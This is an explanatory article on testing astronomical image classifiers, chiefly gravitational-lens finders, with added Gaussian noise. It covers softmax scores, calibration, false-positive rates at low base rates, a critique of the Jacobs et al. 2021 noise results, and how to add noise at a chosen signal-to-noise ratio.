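# Testing an image classifier with rising Gaussian noise: uncertain scores, confident rejection and false positives in rare-event searches

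## What the test does and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into fixed classes. In a noise test, the tester takes pictures whose class is certain, adds increasing amounts of random noise, and records how a trained classifier's scores change as the contents of the pictures become harder to see. The test matters most in searches for rare things, where a small shift in the scores of unclear pictures can multiply the false alarms.

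Take one picture from such a search: a large reddish galaxy with a faint blue arc curving round it. The arc is a second galaxy, far behind the first, whose light the gravity of the first has bent on its way to the telescope. Astronomers call the arrangement a strong gravitational lens. (In other lenses the background galaxy appears as several separate images, or as a complete ring.) A network trained to find lenses scores the picture between 0, for no lens, and 1, for a lens. The tester then makes three noisier copies. In the first the arc is grainy but plain. In the second only someone who knows where to look can find it, and in the third it has vanished, though the bright middle of the nearer galaxy still shows. Two networks might score the four versions like this (the numbers are imaginary):

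| Version of the picture | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Light noise | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Moderate noise | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Heavy noise | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The last copy is still correctly labelled "lens", because noise does not alter what the telescope was pointing at, but its pixels no longer support that label. A classifier might give it an uncertain score, such as 0.51, or confidently reject it with a score such as 0.02. The low score contradicts the label, but it can be reasonable because very few galaxies are lenses, and one with no visible arc is very probably not a lens. In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021) found both tendencies in the average scores of two networks with the same design but different training images.

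### From pixels to an event score

*Enhancing deep-learning models* (Fogliardi, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) describes a lens finder for the Euclid space telescope that has the usual stages. The input is an image of 100 by 100 pixels. A deep stack of layers, the backbone, condenses the pixels into 1,024 numbers that represent visual patterns such as shapes and textures. A much smaller stack, the classification head, reduces these to 512 numbers, then 128, and finally two, one for "non-lens" and one for "lens".

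In a typical network of this kind the last two numbers start out as raw values of any size, positive or negative. Call the raw value for the event *a* and the raw value for the non-event *b*. The softmax function converts them into two positive shares that add up to 1, and the event's share is

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a − b.

Here p is the event score, the network's output between 0 and 1 for "this image contains the event". The right-hand form of the equation is the sigmoid function. Some networks have a single raw output and apply the sigmoid to it directly, which is equivalent for two classes. z is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A z of 0 gives an event score of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, 4 gives 0.98, and −4 gives 0.02.

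A score of 0.5 therefore requires the two raw values to be almost equal, and a gap of only 4 in either direction gives a score that looks nearly certain. The formula does not move the score towards 0.5 when an image is unreadable. The value of z depends on how the layers process noisy pixels, and if training never included such pixels, it has not shaped that response. Jacobs and Glazebrook's team call a network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data "undefined and unpredictable".

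The network also cannot abstain. The two shares must add up to 1, so every image is scored somewhere between lens and non-lens, and a score near 0.5 is the closest the network can come to "cannot tell". *Finding high-redshift strong lenses in DES using convolutional neural networks* (2018), a search of images from the Dark Energy Survey, listed the restriction to two categories among the likely reasons for its false positives and suggested training with more.

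The correct-class score is the score the network gives to an image's true class. It is useful for testing because it is high whenever the network is right. For an event, it equals the event score, and for a non-event, it equals one minus the event score. If the event score is 0.02, the correct-class score is 0.98 for an ordinary galaxy and 0.02 for a lens.

### Adding the noise

A program adds Gaussian noise to an image by drawing a random number for each pixel from a normal distribution centred on zero and adding it to the pixel's value, which makes some pixels brighter and others darker. The noise level is the standard deviation of these numbers. About 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of zero and about 95% within two. A noise level is meaningful only with the scale of the pixel values. A level of 30 leaves most photographs readable if pixel values run from 0 to 255, but it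 makes an image unrecognisable if the tester has first rescaled its pixel values to a standard deviation of 1.

How noise affects an image also depends on the strength of the original signal. The signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) is the strength of the signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise, either for a single pixel or for a whole object. Telescope images already contain noise, so a "clean" image is one with no added noise. People can miss faint lenses too. In *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026) mixed simulated lenses into the images that volunteers and experts were checking, and the inspectors were much more likely to identify those with a high S/N.

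The whole test then runs as follows.

1. Collect labelled images that the network did not see in training, some with the event and some without.
2. Choose a series of noise levels, from zero up to a level at which an expert can no longer see the event.
3. At each level, add fresh Gaussian noise to every image, and prepare the result exactly as the network expects its inputs.
4. Record the event score of every noisy image and work out its correct-class score.
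5. For each noise level, calculate the mean and the standard deviation of the scores, separately for events and non-events, and keep the individual scores as well.
6. Plot the results against the noise level.

The noise test is a special case of what Jacobs and colleagues call a sensitivity probe, in which the tester varies one property of the images and tracks the classifier's score for the correct class. They used groups of at least a few hundred images, enough to give a steady average. Their software package, Sensie, automates the procedure for any trained classifier and can fit a straight line to the mean score as the property changes. The tester needs the labels and the outputs but not the network's weights.

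Results for events and non-events need to be kept separate because overall accuracy can hide how a network responds to noise. If the test set is half lenses and half ordinary galaxies, overall accuracy falls to 50% whether the network calls every noisy image a lens, calls every one a non-lens, or guesses.

### Four responses to heavy noise

In an uncertain response, each image's score moves close to 0.5. In a scattered response, some scores are near 0 and the others near 1, so their mean is near 0.5 even though each score is confident. In confident rejection, nearly all images score near 0, including those that contain the event. In confident acceptance, nearly all images score near 1, whether or not they contain the event.

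Confident rejection is wrong for events and right for non-events. As the noise rises, the correct-class score falls towards 0 for lenses and climbs towards 1 for ordinary galaxies. The climb doesn't mean that the network identifies ordinary galaxies better through noise, because it would give almost any image the same low event score. Confident acceptance is the reverse, with a high event score for almost any image. Jacobs and colleagues found something similar when they blurred their test images instead of adding noise. One network's event scores for ordinary galaxies rose past 0.5 as the blur increased.

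### Thresholds and error rates

A search keeps an image as a candidate if its event score is above a chosen threshold. *Testing Convolutional Neural Networks for finding strong gravitational lenses in KiDS* (2018), a study for the Kilo-Degree Survey of the southern sky, used a threshold of 0.8 when it counted the lenses its networks missed. Other teams change the threshold during a search. In an earlier search, Jacobs and his colleagues began with candidates above 0.99 and lowered the threshold until they were finding too few lenses to justify further inspection. Lowering a threshold can only add candidates, both lenses and false positives.

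In a hypothetical search of 10,000 galaxies, 10 are lenses. At the chosen threshold, the network keeps 108 candidates, made up of 8 lenses and 100 other galaxies. Four standard measures describe the outcome.

| Measure | Definition | In this search |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of true events among all images searched | 10 of 10,000, or 0.1% |
| Completeness | Share of true events that score above the threshold | 8 of 10, or 80% |
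| False-positive rate | Share of non-events that score above the threshold | 100 of 9,990, or about 1% |
| Precision | Share of candidates that are true events | 8 of 108, or about 7% |

Astronomers use "completeness" for what computer scientists call recall or the true-positive rate, as Vincken, Lines and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning machine learning*, a comparison of five Euclid lens finders. Astronomers often call precision "purity" or "reliability".

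The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms, but they divide by different totals. Jacobs and Glazebrook (2017), in *Finding strong lenses in CFHTLS using convolutional neural networks*, report a search of 1.4 million galaxies from a survey with the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope. The search produced 2,465 candidates, of which they judged 2,097 to be false positives. The false-positive rate was therefore about 0.15%, but the precision was about 15%, so an astronomer going through the list would reject roughly six out of seven candidates.

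The low base rate causes the gap. In *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A*, Lines, Holloway and colleagues (2026) estimate that fewer than 1 in 1,000 observed galaxies are strong lenses, because the telescope, the nearer galaxy and the farther one must line up almost perfectly. The exact rate depends on which objects are searched and how much confidence is required to count one as a lens. Fogliardi and colleagues expect about one lens in every 10,000 images that the Euclid networks score. Lines and colleagues list 15,072 high-confidence candidates from 68 million objects, or roughly two in 10,000.

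### Calibration, and the score for an empty picture

A network is well calibrated if its scores, which lie between 0 and 1, match how often events occur. Only then can a score be read as a probability. If a well-calibrated network gives 50 images a score of about 0.8, about 40 of them contain the event.

Lens finders often fail this check. According to Holloway and colleagues, a threshold of 0.9 could yield samples of significantly different purity for different Euclid networks. They set aside 50 square degrees of sky, had volunteers and then experts inspect the high-scoring objects there, and used the grades to work out the purity corresponding to each network's scores. Vincken and colleagues report that one network rarely gave scores close to 1 on that same patch, but the objects that received them were mostly real lenses. They also report that another network gave such scores to many definite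 lenses and to a fair number of objects that the experts had rejected.

Calibration is always relative to a population of images, and that population largely determines what a heavily noisy picture should score. If the picture carries no information at all, its calibrated score is the fraction of lenses in the population it comes from, which is 0.5 for a test set that is half lenses and the base rate for images from the sky.

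Space Warps, the volunteer project that checks Euclid's candidates, applies this principle openly. Holloway and colleagues report that every image starts with a lens probability of 5 in 10,000, and each volunteer's vote raises or lowers it by an amount that depends on that volunteer's record on training images. The method treats newcomers with no record as guessing at random, so their votes leave the probability unchanged. An image that received only such votes would stay at 0.0005, a log-odds of about −7.6, rather than move to 0.5.

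By that standard, the second network's score of 0.02 is too high, if anything. It is also wrong for this picture, which contains a lens, and a search with any ordinary threshold would miss the lens.

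## The lens-finder experiment that found two responses to noise

The imaginary scores in the opening table follow the behaviour of two real networks, which Jacobs and colleagues call Network A and Network B. They tested both because a lens search with a hidden preference, say for lenses of one colour, gives astronomers a distorted sample. Noise was one of eight properties they examined, alongside colour, blur and the brightness of the galaxies. They rated its importance as medium, and in their conclusions they mention it only as one of several things that make performance decline smoothly. They cover the two networks' different responses to noise in one paragraph and a pair of graphs.

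### Two networks trained on different non-lenses

Both networks take images 100 pixels square, which span 26.3 arcseconds of sky (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Each has ten convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns such as edges and arcs. Two fully connected layers of 256 units each then combine those patterns into a score. Each network has over 12 million adjustable parameters.

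The team trained each network on about 150,000 simulated lenses and a similar number of non-lenses. To simulate a lens, they took a real image of a large elliptical galaxy, the smooth, rounded, usually reddish type that most often acts as a lens, and used the program LensPop to add the distorted light of a simulated galaxy behind it. Both networks learned from this kind of lens, but each had a different set of non-lenses.

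| | Lenses in training | Non-lenses in training | What separates the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Elliptical galaxies with a simulated background galaxy | Elliptical galaxies alone | The background galaxy's light |
| Network B | Elliptical galaxies with a simulated background galaxy | Random sources from the survey: elliptical and spiral galaxies, merging galaxies, stars | The background galaxy's light, and the presence of a large elliptical |

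The group had used both kinds of non-lens before, and Jacobs, Collett and colleagues (2019) explain why in *An extended catalog of galaxy-galaxy strong gravitational lenses discovered in DES*. If the same ellipticals appear in both classes, a network cannot tell the classes apart by a flaw in how the ellipticals look, so it has to use the light of the background galaxy. But its training set then contains no spiral galaxies, whose arms can look like lensed arcs. Random survey sources supply the spirals, along with the long streams of stars that galaxies pull out of one another in close passes. In that search, the purest group of candidates consisted of images that got the top score from two networks, one trained with each kind of non-lens.

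The 2021 study presents Networks A and B as the networks behind that search, which contributed most of a catalogue of 511 probable or definite lenses. But the 2019 networks had four convolutional layers, compared with ten in Networks A and B, and their fully connected layers had 1,024 units each. The noise results therefore describe the ten-layer networks and apply to the catalogue only by analogy.

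### How Sensie turns a test set into a curve

Sensie, the software used for the probe, can test a classifier in two ways. The first uses test images that already differ in some known property. To study faint lenses, for instance, Jacobs and his co-authors sorted 4,000 simulated lenses by brightness into 20 groups of about 200 and compared the groups' scores. The noise test needs the second method, in which the tester writes a short function, called the perturber, that takes the test images and a number *p* and returns altered images. Here the perturber adds Gaussian noise at level *p*.

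The software then works through a list of values for *p*. According to the documentation for Sensie, the default is ten values between 0 and 1, so a tester who wants noise levels up to 30 has to set the range. At each value the program alters the whole test set and collects the correct-class scores. If s₁ is the correct-class score of the first image, s₂ that of the second, and so on for N images, the mean at that level is

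s̄(p) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

The program also calculates the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose that at some noise level three lenses have event scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Their correct-class scores are the same numbers, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. Three ordinary galaxies with event scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have correct-class scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.08. Pooling all six gives a mean of 0.65, which is not close to the mean of either group.

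The graph shows the mean against *p*, with bars that extend one standard deviation above and below it. Jacobs and his co-authors treat a falling mean and lengthening bars as signs of declining performance. But short bars can also accompany poor performance in a noise test, because a network that wrongly gives nearly every noisy lens a score close to 0 produces a low mean with short bars.

When Sensie fits a straight line to the curve, it reports the slope, which is the change in mean score per unit of *p*, with a range of plausible values from Bayesian regression. Jacobs warns that the fit means less when the curve is not straight, and noise curves usually level out. For example, if the mean score falls from 1 to 0.5 as the noise level rises from 0 to 10, then stays at 0.5 up to 30, the slope is -0.05 over the first stretch and 0 over the second. A single line through all the points describes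 neither stretch. Sensie's instructions suggest curved fits for such cases, to find the region where the network is most sensitive.

### Lenses and non-lenses under rising noise

The general test set contained 5,000 simulated lenses, 5,000 elliptical galaxies, 5,000 real sources of all types, and 500 known lenses or strong candidates. None of these images were in the networks' training data. For the noise test, Jacobs and colleagues standardised the images so that the pixel values in each colour band had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation that rose from 0 to 30. They report that this lowered the average S/N per pixel from 20 to about 0.5.

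The order of the steps matters because adding noise of 30 to an image whose own spread is 1 gives pixel values with a spread of about 30. Unless the team rescaled the images afterwards, which they do not mention, the noisiest images reached the networks with about thirty times the contrast of a training image. The networks may therefore have been responding partly to extreme pixel values, which would make it hard to say how they would respond to a real exposure that is merely faint.

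As the noise increased, Network A's mean score for simulated lenses fell to about 0.5, as did its mean correct-class score for non-lenses. The paper reports high scatter in both sets of scores and calls this pattern uncertainty, although widely scattered scores can also average 0.5. Network B increasingly scored the noisy lenses as non-lenses, while its correct-class score for real non-lenses rose.

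Network B's event scores fell towards "no lens" for both lenses and ordinary galaxies, as in confident rejection. Network A's average event score fell to 0.5 for lenses and rose to 0.5 for ordinary galaxies.

The team repeated the noise test on 116 images of real lens candidates from the survey and found results consistent with those on the simulations. This makes it unlikely that the contrast comes only from LensPop's artificial arcs. However, the check included no non-lenses, so it tested only whether scores for lenses fall, not whether Network B classifies ordinary galaxies more confidently as noise rises. The real lenses in the general test set also came from the 2019 catalogue, and neural networks had picked out 485 of its 511 candidates by their high scores. If the 116 came from there too, they under-represent the kind of lens that networks tend to miss.

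### The remark about balanced accuracy

Jacobs and his co-authors add that on a balanced test set, half lenses and half non-lenses, the overall accuracy "will be the same in both cases". The remark is correct at the noisy end of the test, where accuracy on such a set falls to 50% however a network responds. A short calculation shows why. Count a score above 0.5 as a verdict of "lens", and let *q* be the share of noisy images that get one. If the noise has erased every difference between the classes, *q* is the same for both. The network is then right about a share *q* of the lenses and a share 1 − *q* of the non-lenses, and on a balanced set its accuracy is

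(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 1/2.

The value of *q*, which is near 0 for Network B, drops out.

At moderate noise the argument fails, because the images still hold some information and one network may use it better than the other. Suppose one network still recognises 40% of lenses and rejects 99% of non-lenses, while the other gets 60% right in each class. Their balanced accuracies are 69.5% and 60%. The authors plotted results for a balanced set in the colour and blur tests but not in the noise test, so their remark is based on reasoning, with no measurements at moderate noise.

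### Do the training images explain the difference?

The authors trace the contrast to the features that each network learned from its training set. When noise hides the shape of a lens, they write, Network A becomes uncertain and Network B becomes certain that there is no lens. They do not explain the steps in between, but their description of the training sets suggests an explanation. Network A's training set had ellipticals in both classes, so the only useful evidence of a lens was the light of the background galaxy. Network B's training set had a large elliptical in every lens and in only some of the non-lenses, so the elliptical was also evidence of a lens. Noise hides both signs from Network B, and what remains may look more like the miscellaneous sources that it learned to reject.

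This is plausible, but one network of each kind is weak support for it. Training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on identical images can treat unfamiliar inputs differently. For *Finding high-redshift strong lenses in DES using convolutional neural networks*, the same group had already trained ten networks with only ellipticals as negatives and ten with random survey sources as negatives. A noise test on two such sets of ten would show whether the response depends on the training images or varies between training runs.

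Another experiment in the 2021 study complicates the explanation. Jacobs and colleagues set every pixel within a disk at the centre of each image to zero, and enlarged the disk step by step. Network A's mean score for simulated lenses fell from 0.85 with a disk 0.9 arcseconds in radius to 0.12 with a disk 2 arcseconds in radius, which is wide enough to cover the arcs of a typical lens in this survey. Network B's scores fell faster. Neither network's scores for non-lenses worsened at any disk size.

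Network A confidently rejects lenses when a clean mask hides the arc, so its drift to 0.5 under noise cannot be a general response to missing lens features. A narrower explanation fits both results. An image with its centre blanked out still has the smooth surroundings of a training image but lacks the background light that marked a lens, so Network A scores it as a non-lens. An image with strong noise resembles nothing in either training class. Predicting how a network will score such images requires a more general theory.

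### Blur changes the pattern

The team also blurred the test images, which smears fine detail without adding grain. The two networks again responded differently from each other, but not in the same ways as they had to noise. The table gives the results as event scores, so a rise always means "more like a lens".

| Network and test images | As noise increases | As blur increases |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, lenses | Falls to a mean of about 0.5 | Falls, eventually below 0.5 |
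| Network A, non-lenses | Rises to a mean of about 0.5, with high scatter | Rises above 0.5 |
| Network B, lenses | Falls towards "no lens" | Falls, eventually below 0.5 |
| Network B, non-lenses | Falls further towards "no lens" | Rises to about 0.5 and stays there |

Network A increasingly classified blurred non-lenses as lenses. Jacobs and his co-authors infer that it had become sensitive to the exact look of the ellipticals in its training set, including how their light fades from the centre outwards and how sharp the images are. A galaxy that departed from that look scored as a lens even with no background galaxy added to it. Under blur, Network B's mean score was near 0.5 on the same class of image that noise had made it reject more firmly. "Uncertain" and "confident" therefore describe only how a network responds to one kind of damage.

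Network A showed the same tendency on the 116 real candidates. A small amount of blur raised their scores before more blur lowered them. According to the paper, the same blur also raises the scores of non-lenses, so the number of false positives in a search would "increase dramatically". On a test set containing only lenses, the higher scores would look like an improvement.

The blur results contain some apparent inconsistencies. The methods give a blur width of 0 to 3 pixels, or up to 0.8 arcseconds, but the results describe robust performance until about 5 pixels, and the summary table lists widths up to 7.9 arcseconds, about 30 pixels. The description of Network A also seems inconsistent. If its mean correct-class score is below 0.5 for both lenses and non-lenses, its average on a balanced set should also be below 0.5, yet the paper reports that it settles at 50%. These statements can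 all be roughly true if the shortfalls are small or occur at different amounts of blur. The rise in Network A's scores for blurred non-lenses is the firmer finding, since the paper returns to it when interpreting the real candidates.

### The inference about false positives

Based on the noise test, the authors expect Network B's behaviour to give fewer false positives in images with a low S/N, but also lower completeness. They consider this behaviour better for a search because lenses are so rare that a candidate without clear lensing features should be rejected rather than given a middling score.

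The noise test did not measure either effect. It reports average scores but no false-positive rates, and a score of 0.5 is well below the thresholds that lens searches commonly use. The loss of completeness follows more directly, since lenses that score near 0 will fail any ordinary threshold.

The group's real searches compare the same two kinds of training set on images from the sky. In the earlier search, *Finding high-redshift strong lenses in DES using convolutional neural networks*, the ten networks trained with elliptical-only negatives gave 156,776 of about 1.06 million sources an average score above 0.5. The ten trained with random survey sources did so for only 9,328. Candidates that astronomers graded as probable or definite lenses averaged 0.97 with the first ten networks and 0.39 with the second. The group describes this trade-off, in which training with random sources produces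 far fewer high scores but carries a real risk of losing lenses.

The larger 2019 search suggests the opposite. Of the 7.9 million sources in its catalogue, 64,525 scored above 0.5 with a network trained on elliptical-type negatives alone, and 1,840,383, or 23%, with a network trained on negatives from the survey catalogue. That share is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of at least 99% that Jacobs and colleagues report for their 2019 networks on held-out images, from which they expected up to 80,000 false positives. Because this discrepancy is unexplained, the counts are poor evidence for or against a rule about training sets. Neither search added noise to its images, so neither tests the inference.

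The 2019 search does show that a low S/N does not guarantee rejection. Two networks, one of each kind, gave the top score of 1.0 to 1,175 images. Astronomers sorted the false positives among them by likely cause and attributed about 10% to low S/N, meaning that the object could be a lens but the image was not deep enough to tell. These images received the top score despite their noise, even from the network trained on random survey sources. They do not show how many other faint images that network rejected.

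### Gaps in the evidence

The study summarizes the individual scores in the noise test only with means and error bars. It has no histogram of scores at any noise level, so it cannot show whether Network A's response was uncertain or scattered. The software, Sensie, encourages this kind of summary. Its documentation describes a test result as a list of means and standard deviations, and lists functions for plotting and fitting them but none for drawing a histogram.

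Other accounts of the work add little on noise. The abstract of the journal version, published online in *Astronomy and Computing* in December 2021, covers colour, image sharpness, hidden regions and brightness, but not noise. The slides for *Probing Neural Networks in Astronomy*, a talk at the University of Melbourne (Jacobs, 2020), have result pages for colour, blur, hidden regions and several other properties, but none for noise. The study raises the questions of when a network can no longer recognise a lens and how this compares with a human expert, but it reports neither a cut-off nor a human comparison. Its example image goes from an S/N of 14 to about 2, a much narrower range than the stated 20 to 0.5.

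The most consequential omission is which non-lenses each network was given in the noise test. In the colour test, Network A was tested on elliptical galaxies and Network B on other real galaxies from the survey, matching the non-lenses each had trained on. If the noise test did the same, the two curves for non-lenses differ in their images as well as in their networks, and a spiral galaxy under noise may simply be easier to reject than an elliptical. The curves for simulated lenses do not have this problem as long as both networks were given the same lenses, so the contrast between a mean of 0.5 and a growing certainty of "no lens" is most reliable there. Running both networks on the same 5,000 ellipticals, and then on the same 5,000 survey sources, would separate the effect of the network from that of the images. The general test set already contained both groups.

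## Adding noise at a known signal-to-noise ratio

In the noisiest images used by Jacobs and colleagues, the added noise has a standard deviation of 30 and the S/N is about 0.5 per pixel. The standard deviation is enough to generate the noise, but comparing the test with another survey or with a human inspector requires the S/N, which also depends on the object's brightness, the number of pixels it covers and the noise already in the image. It is easier to choose the S/N first and calculate the noise level from it than to reconstruct the relation between the two afterwards.

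### Per-pixel and whole-object ratios

The per-pixel S/N is S/σ, where S is the light that an object contributes to one pixel, with the sky background subtracted, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in that pixel.

For a whole object, the tester adds up its pixels. The signals of N equally bright pixels add up to N × S. Independent noise partly cancels, because some pixels come out too bright and others too dark, so the noise of the sum grows only to √N × σ. Hence

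whole-object S/N = (N × S) / (√N × σ) = √N × (S/σ).

An object with a per-pixel S/N of 0.5 spread over 400 equally bright pixels has a whole-object S/N of √400 × 0.5 = 10. No single pixel stands out, but the object's total brightness is ten times a typical random fluctuation over the same area, so a low per-pixel S/N does not prove that the event has become undetectable. If some pixels are brighter than others, the best method gives the bright ones more weight, and the whole-object S/N becomes √(S₁² + S₂² + … + S_N²) / σ. When all N pixels are equally bright, this equals √N times the per-pixel S/N.

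The signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) measures the information in the image, but a network may use only part of it. Hausen and Robertson (2020), in *Morpheus*, tested a network that classifies every pixel of an astronomical image. They inserted artificial point sources with an S/N between 1 and 25, measured over a small aperture rather than per pixel. As the S/N fell below about 15, the number of pixels the network assigned to the sources dropped rapidly. Hausen and Robertson expect the network to miss real objects below this limit, which they say probably depends on the training sample.

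In a lens image, the relevant S/N is that of the arc, not the brighter galaxy in front. The arc is easy to measure in simulated lenses because the simulator produces the arc's light separately before adding it to the galaxy's. For a real lens, someone has to outline the arc by hand.

Published signal-to-noise ratios are often not comparable. Lai, Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning Denoising of Radio Signals for Ultra-High-Energy Cosmic-Ray Detection*, divide the peak of a radio pulse by the standard deviation of the entire recording, including the pulse. They warn against comparing the result with ratios that take the noise from a separate stretch of the recording. By their definition, even a noiseless recording has a finite ratio, because the pulse adds to the denominator. The same happens when an astronomer divides by the standard deviation of a whole galaxy image instead of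 that of an empty patch of sky.

### How much noise to add

Suppose a pixel has signal S and existing noise n, and the target S/N is R. Variances of independent noise add, so extra noise with standard deviation a brings the total to √(n² + a²). Setting S / √(n² + a²) equal to R and solving for a gives

a = √((S/R)² − n²).

With S = 20 and n = 1, a target signal-to-noise ratio of 5 requires a total noise of 20/5 = 4, so the added Gaussian noise must have a standard deviation of √(4² − 1²) = √15 ≈ 3.87.

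| Target S/N per pixel | Noise to add | Whole-object S/N over 400 equal pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 400 |
| 5 | 3.87 | 100 |
| 2 | 9.95 | 40 |
| 0.5 | about 40 | 10 |
| 0.05 | about 400 | 1 |

The existing noise matters only at the top of the table. The formula has no solution for a target above S/n, since adding noise cannot raise an image's signal-to-noise ratio. If the target is for the whole object, the tester divides it by √N and uses the result as R.

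Adding the same noise to every image in a test set imitates a survey of a certain depth, and bright lenses stay visible at higher noise levels than faint ones. This suits a test meant to predict the results of a search. Adjusting the noise so that every lens has the same S/N removes the effect of differences in brightness and shows the network's response more clearly. Ordinary galaxies have no arc from which to calculate an S/N, so when the noise is adjusted for each lens, each non-lens should get the noise level of a randomly chosen lens. Otherwise the two classes differ in noise as well as in content.

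### Noise before or after standardisation

Jacobs and colleagues added noise to standardised images, which raised the spread of the pixel values from 1 to about 30. If the software then standardises the noisy images again, it divides both the noise and the galaxy's signal by about 30.

| Version of the image | Spread of pixel values | Signal in a pixel that began 15 units above the mean |
|---|---|---|
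| Standardised, no added noise | 1 | 15 |
| Noise of 30 added after standardising | about 30 | 15 |
| The same, standardised again | 1 | 0.5 |

Both noisy versions have the same S/N because the division shrinks signal and noise equally. But their pixel values differ by a factor of thirty, and large inputs alone can make some networks more confident.

Which version a network receives in a real search depends on the software that prepares its images. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that separates new or changing objects in the sky from image faults. Its software processes each small image separately. It clips the most extreme 1% of values at each end, compresses the bright values with an arcsinh function, subtracts the median and divides by a measure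 of the typical deviation from the median. After these steps, a noisier exposure would have about the usual spread of pixel values but a fainter source. Software that divides every image by one constant, calculated once from the training set, would keep the extra spread in the network's input.

The safest procedure is to add the noise to the raw image and then run the search's own software unchanged. Telescope noise enters before the arcsinh compression, so Gaussian noise added after it does not correspond to any real exposure.

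Running both the enlarged and the rescaled versions is still worthwhile. If a network confidently rejects noisy lenses only when their pixel values are enlarged, the scale of the input is probably the cause. If it rejects them in both versions, the loss of the arc is a likelier cause. Networks A and B would be good candidates for this comparison.

### What a noise level of 30 implies in the 2021 study

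The 2021 paper gives no formula for its S/N, so the following arithmetic is a reconstruction. If the ratio is a pixel's brightness divided by its noise, an S/N of 0.5 at a noise level of 30 requires a brightness of about 15, in units of the image's standard deviation.

Few pixels can be that bright, because the squared pixel values of a standardised image average 1. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, they add up to 10,000. A pixel with a value of 15 contributes 225 to that total, so at most 44 pixels can have that value. The figure of 0.5 can therefore describe the bright core of a galaxy, but not a typical pixel and probably not the arc.

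The same total limits what remains visible at the noisiest level. The weighted formula gives a combined S/N of at most √10,000 / 30, or 3.3, for everything in one colour band. If the arc accounts for 1% of the summed squares, its S/N is √100 / 30, or 0.33, and combining four such bands raises it only to 0.67. At that noise level, the networks were very probably scoring images with no usable trace of the arc, although readers could not have inferred this from the quoted 0.5 per pixel. These limits assume that the team standardised each image separately. If they used one mean and one standard deviation for the whole test set, bright galaxies could exceed them.

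### Clipping, photon noise and correlated noise

Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel is a reasonable model of the noise in ground-based images of faint galaxies, where most of the noise comes from the glow of the night sky. The model fits other images less well.

Ordinary photographs have a fixed range of pixel values, often 0 to 255, and software usually clips anything outside it to the nearest limit. On a black pixel, clipping turns negative noise into zeros, which raises the average brightness by 0.4 times the noise level and reduces the spread to 0.58 times the noise level. On a scale from 0 to 1, a nominal noise level of 0.38 becomes a spread of about 0.22 in black areas and 0.32 in mid-grey ones. Telescope images rarely need clipping, because they store decimal values and their empty pixels are often negative after the software subtracts the sky. Where clipping is unavoidable,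 the tester should measure the S/N again afterwards.

Photon noise, also called Poisson or shot noise, comes from counting light in discrete packets. A pixel that collects 100 photons on average varies by √100 = 10 from one exposure to the next, which gives an S/N of 10. In a quarter of the exposure time, it collects 25 photons on average and varies by 5, for an S/N of 5. Bright pixels are therefore noisier than dark ones in absolute terms. This affects images of lenses because an arc often overlaps the glow of the nearer galaxy, whose photons add noise to the arc's pixels.

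A tester can imitate a shorter exposure if the images are in photon counts and include the sky background. Keeping each photon with a probability of one quarter, for example, gives the same photon statistics as an exposure a quarter as long, but does not reproduce the noise from the camera's electronics. Uniform Gaussian noise is simpler and easier to compare between studies, so it makes sense to use it for the main series and repeat a few levels with photon noise.

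Noise can also be correlated, so that neighbouring pixels tend to have errors in the same direction. This happens when software shifts and combines exposures and spreads each original pixel over several new ones. *Ultra-deep Ks-band Imaging of the Hubble Frontier Fields* (2016) compares two ways of combining the same exposures. The program SWarp produced images with correlated noise. The other method, drizzling, was set to place each original pixel on only one new pixel. This kept correlations minimal, so the noise of any patch could be calculated directly from the noise of its pixels.

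Correlated noise cancels less well, so the √N formula overstates the whole-object S/N. In an extreme case, the four pixels in each block share a single noise value. The 400 pixels of the earlier example then contain only 100 independent noise values, and the whole-object S/N is 5 instead of 10. Astronomers often estimate the noise without the formula, by measuring the total light in many empty patches of sky and taking the standard deviation.

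The tester can produce correlated noise by smoothing a field of independent Gaussian noise and then rescaling it, which has to come last because smoothing weakens the noise. *A Measurement of The Faint Source Correlation Function* (2008) describes this procedure for Hubble Space Telescope images, using a smoothing disk about one pixel in radius and matching the final noise level to the real data. The study also checks whether the simulated noise is realistic by multiplying images by −1. This turns real sources into dips, so anything a detection program still finds is noise, and simulated noise should produce about as many of these false detections as real noise.

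Each colour band needs its own noise because the bands come from separate exposures. Copying one noise pattern into every band creates blobs that appear in all colours, as real objects do. Hausen and Robertson inserted false signals into only one band, and even those with an S/N of 10 produced no detection.

### Levels, draws and sample size

Evenly spaced noise levels give almost no S/N values in the range where the event goes from clear to doubtful. If a pixel starts at an S/N of 20 and ends at 0.5, ten evenly spaced levels of added noise put it at 20, 4.4, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.1, followed by five values below 1. Halving the S/N at each level, from 20 to 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, covers the range more evenly, and a second run can add levels where the scores change fastest.

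The series should continue until the whole-object S/N of the event is well below 1. Images of pure noise at the same level, processed with the same software, make a good control. When the scores for lenses match those for pure noise, the objects in the image no longer affect the network's output.

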